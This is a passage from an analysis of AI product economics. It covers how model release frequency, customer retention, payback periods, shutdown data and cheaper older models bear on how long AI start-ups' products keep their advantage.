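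The 5 per cent is invented, and the product life it implies depends on which releases count. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, the investor Tunguz (2026) counts about 20 models a month from the major developers. At 5 per cent each, the average product would last one month. He also finds that large gains at the frontier, of at least three points on the Artificial Analysis index, come about every three and a half months. If only those releases counted, the average product would last nearly six years.

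Some products may instead fail when models reach a particular level. For example, a product might become pointless once models score 10 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than they did at its launch. If models improve by 15 points a year, releases every two months would reach that level after eight months, while releases every six months would reach it after twelve. So smaller, more frequent steps can end a product a little sooner, but the pace of progress matters much more.

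Therefore, neither release frequency nor model capability alone determines how long a product lasts. ChatGPT's chat page and Claude's advertising connection threatened products without a large gain in model intelligence. Frequent releases still add testing and migration work, which can ruin a product with thin profits even if no model replaces it.

### Earning back the cost

A product that cost $600,000 to build and earns $100,000 a month after running costs must keep its advantage for six months to pay for itself. In the starting example, three major releases would arrive in that time, and the product would have an 86 per cent chance of lasting that long. With twice as many releases, each just as likely to replace the product, the chance would be 70 per cent.

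Lower development costs shorten the payback period only if prices hold. If AI tools cut the cost to $300,000, the product earns it back in three months. But rivals can use the same tools, and if competition then halves the product's earnings to $50,000 a month, payback takes six months again.

Customers also leave gradually. Poyar's *The AI churn wave* compares about 200 AI companies with roughly 3,300 other software companies during 2025. Gross retention is the share of existing customers' revenue that remains after a year of cancellations and reductions, and net retention adds extra spending by those who stay. The table combines his figures with the payback example, assuming that earnings fall smoothly in line with gross retention and that no new customers arrive.

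| Monthly price of the AI product | Gross retention after a year | Net retention after a year | Months to earn back $600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $250 | 70% | 85% | 6.5 |
| $50 to $249 | 45% | 61% | 7.3 |
| Less than $50 | 23% | 32% | 9.6 |

If a new model ended all sales after six months, the expensive product would have earned back about $558,000 and the cheap one about $451,000. A company with a cheap product therefore needs either a longer advantage or a steady supply of new customers.

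### What the retention and survival figures can show

There is a fair amount of data on whether customers stay with AI products, but very little on why they leave. Poyar's median AI company had gross revenue retention of 40 per cent and net revenue retention of 48 per cent. Median net retention was 82 per cent for business software and 49 per cent for consumer software. AI products as a group therefore retained revenue about as well as consumer software, and many of them are consumer software.

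The largest dataset, from RevenueCat, covers phone apps. It follows more than 50 million subscriptions to 3,519 AI apps for a year each, starting between July 2024 and June 2025. On annual plans, AI apps kept 21.1 per cent of subscriptions, compared with 30.7 per cent for other apps. Even the 30 per cent of AI apps with the highest retention only matched the figure for other apps, which were not selected for high retention.

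Many of these customers probably left because they had got what they wanted. Someone who wants one headshot has no reason to renew, even if image models never improve. Poyar also found that median gross retention at AI companies rose from 27 per cent in January 2025 to 40 per cent in September. Model releases were frequent throughout those months, so they do not seem to have driven customers away at an increasing rate.

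*Retention Is All You Need* (Rodriguez and Immerman, 2025) argues that early losses consist mostly of "AI tourists", who pay for a month or two out of curiosity, and proposes measuring retention from the third month instead. If a product begins with $100 of monthly revenue, has $40 left in month three and $36 in month twelve, this method gives 90 per cent retention, while the usual method, which counts from the start, gives 36 per cent. The later starting point is useful for judging whether committed customers stay. But the company still spent money to attract the tourists, and the measure leaves out a curious customer who switches to ChatGPT after six weeks, which is the kind of replacement this section describes. Rodriguez and Immerman also work for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that profits when AI companies look durable, and they drew their curves from top performers.

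Other retention estimates are much higher. SuccessCoaching puts gross retention at AI companies at 87 per cent, more than twice Poyar's median. Large business customers on long contracts could explain much of that gap. A survey of 342 business software and AI companies, cited by Ambassador, found that median gross retention fell from 88 to 84 per cent, but that figure combines AI companies with older software firms.

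Survival is even harder to measure. In SimpleClosure's *The H1 2026 Shutdown Report* (2026), AI companies make up 14.4 per cent of the closures the firm handled in the first half of 2026, down from 17.7 per cent two years earlier. These figures can't be used as failure rates because they leave out the companies that stayed open. If SimpleClosure's total rose by more than 23 per cent over those two years, the number of AI closures went up even as their share fell. The report contradicts itself about that number. It says in one place that AI closures were the fewest in the firm's history, and denies in another that fewer AI companies were closing.

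The AI companies that closed had a median age of 2.3 years, compared with 3.8 for the rest. This doesn't show that AI companies close sooner, because most of them hadn't existed long enough to close at an older age. One person's *AI Startup Survival Tracker* (2026) classed 51 of 578 AI companies as likely dead in May 2026 and 24 as thriving, but 389 were too ambiguous to classify either way.

Founders' explanations don't settle whether a better model replaced their product. Lack of money made up 28.1 per cent of the reasons given to SimpleClosure, and a company whose customers had all moved to Claude could easily give that reason. Other failures plainly had different causes. Entrepreneur India's *YC-Backed AI Startup CodeParrot Shuts Down After Struggles With Growth* describes a coding tool that never earned more than $1,500 a month after its last change of direction. Character.ai, a chatbot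 company that filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, had faced lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, and Google had hired away its founders.

None of these datasets links a cancellation or closure to a particular model release. The claim that better models are wiping out the products built on earlier ones therefore rests mainly on anecdotes and investors' opinions. A payment company could test it by checking whether cancellations rise more after a release for products whose function the new model covers than for similar products whose function it doesn't.

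### Products that improve with the model

Sam Altman advised start-ups to assume that models would keep improving. He warned those building small fixes for GPT-4's weaknesses, "We're gonna steamroll you." Pike reports that Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, proposed asking a company whether it would be excited by a model 100 times better. A company that wants to be first in line for that model probably has a product that gains from progress, while one that is worried by the idea probably has a product that depends on the current model's faults.

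Copy.ai gained in this way after GPT-4, as did Lovable after Claude 4. But the test doesn't account for competition. Lovable would have passed it, and so would every other company selling an app builder. A product also has to remain better than using the new model directly, and a model 100 times better might build the whole app from a sentence. OpenAI has an interest in giving this advice, because companies that follow it become eager customers for its next model.

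Waiting for a better model also costs money. In 2024, Pike expected the next big leap around the end of 2025, and the teams he worked with had to decide whether to keep refining prompts or wait. A team of five costing $75,000 a month would spend $1.2 million in 16 months. If the model arrived on time, competitors who had started only a month before its release would have the same model and most of that money left. Building before the model arrives makes most sense when the team gains something else of value in the meantime, such as customers or a good set of tests.

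### Data, connections and customers

Good models are easy to rent, so a lasting advantage probably has to come from something other than the model. Rogers (2026), in *I worked with Steve Jobs at Apple*, compares AI companies with the small firms whose products Apple copied into its operating systems. Tile, which made tracking tags, lost its advantage when Apple's own tag got deeper access to the iPhone. Dropbox, Spotify and the password manager 1Password survived similar competition. Dropbox and 1Password survived partly by moving from a simple consumer feature to systems that whole companies relied on.

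Rogers concludes that AI companies should build their products into their customers' approvals, compliance checks and records, so that removing them would be painful. Poyar's figures fit this advice, since AI products costing more than $250 a month kept customers about as well as ordinary business software did. But expensive products may keep their customers just because large companies are slow to cancel. Rogers, who invests in start-ups, also chose his examples knowing how they had turned out, so they can't show how often the strategy works.

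Experience with a model can be an advantage too. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a simplified market in which a firm adapts one developer's model and can later switch to a newcomer's. By running the product, the firm learns which prompts, tests and connections work, which makes the next model from the same family cheaper to adapt. Suppose adapting the next Claude would cost the firm $20,000 and adapting a Gemini model $60,000. Gemini would have to be worth $40,000 more to the firm to justify switching. This experience protects the firm against less experienced rivals, but it also gives the model's developer more power over the firm.

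Stock-market investors may be drawing a similar distinction. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares share prices around the launches of two Chinese models, R1 and Kimi K3, 18 months apart. The overall movements were almost the same size but differed greatly in composition. The paper advises investors to pay less attention to which model leads a public ranking than to who owns the complements, the things that make a model valuable in use. That finding is about listed companies, and a start-up with 200 customers may own few complements.

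Connections to other companies' systems are probably the least secure of these advantages, because those companies can open them to everyone. Ryze's link to Meta's advertising system was valuable until Claude had one too, and its link to Google's was unusual only while Claude lacked access. Customers' data has the same weakness if customers can give it to another agent, as Notion Mail's users could with their email. An advantage should last longer if the product creates records that exist nowhere else, such as ten years of an insurer's decisions and the reasons for each one.

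### When an older model is good enough

Many tasks don't need the best model. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, publishes how many tokens each popular model handles. Tunguz combined these figures with Artificial Analysis scores for 30 weeks, from November 2025 to May 2026. About 84 per cent of the tokens went to models that scored more than 10 per cent below that week's best. The share going to models within 10 per cent of the best fell from 17.5 per cent in the first 13 weeks to 14.6 per cent in the last 13.

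In one week of August 2026, six models handled 80 per cent of the tokens in the sample. On average they scored 77 per cent as high as the best model and cost $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5. For a job like sorting invoices, a model with that score may make no more mistakes than the best one.

OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, however. Its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and those companies may be the most likely to want the best model. Tunguz acknowledges this bias and also cites figures from Ramp, a business payments company, that partly avoid it. A month after launch, Fable 5 accounted for 6 per cent of Anthropic tokens in Ramp's data and 11 per cent of spending on Anthropic.

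Frontier models' share of tokens also understates their share of spending. If 16 per cent of tokens cost $20 per million and the rest cost $0.50, the expensive models would account for 88 per cent of spending. At $10 per million, the price Tunguz gives for Fable 5 in discussing Ramp's data, they would still account for 79 per cent. Older and weaker models could therefore do most of the routine work while developers earn most of their revenue from new ones. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement to investors that models less than six months old brought in over 80 per cent of its revenue.

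A given level of capability also becomes cheaper over time. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scored 150.0 when OpenAI released it in August 2025. The small GPT-5.4 mini scored 148.7 the following March, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. The uncertainty in each score is larger than these differences, so the three models are roughly equal. Within nine months, a company satisfied with GPT-5 could switch to a smaller model or run an open-weight one itself.

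These scores don't show how fast the price of that capability fell. Tunguz's comparison doesn't either, because his six models are weaker as well as cheaper. A proper measurement would track the lowest price at which any model could complete the same tasks to the same standard, including the cost of failed attempts.

Even so, the savings can be large enough to shorten the payback period. Suppose the product that earns $100,000 a month uses a billion tokens a month, which cost $20,000. At $0.50 per million, the same tokens would cost $500, so the product would earn $119,500 a month and pay back its $600,000 in about five months instead of six. Rivals can make the same switch, and if they pass the saving on to customers, the product's price will have to fall too.
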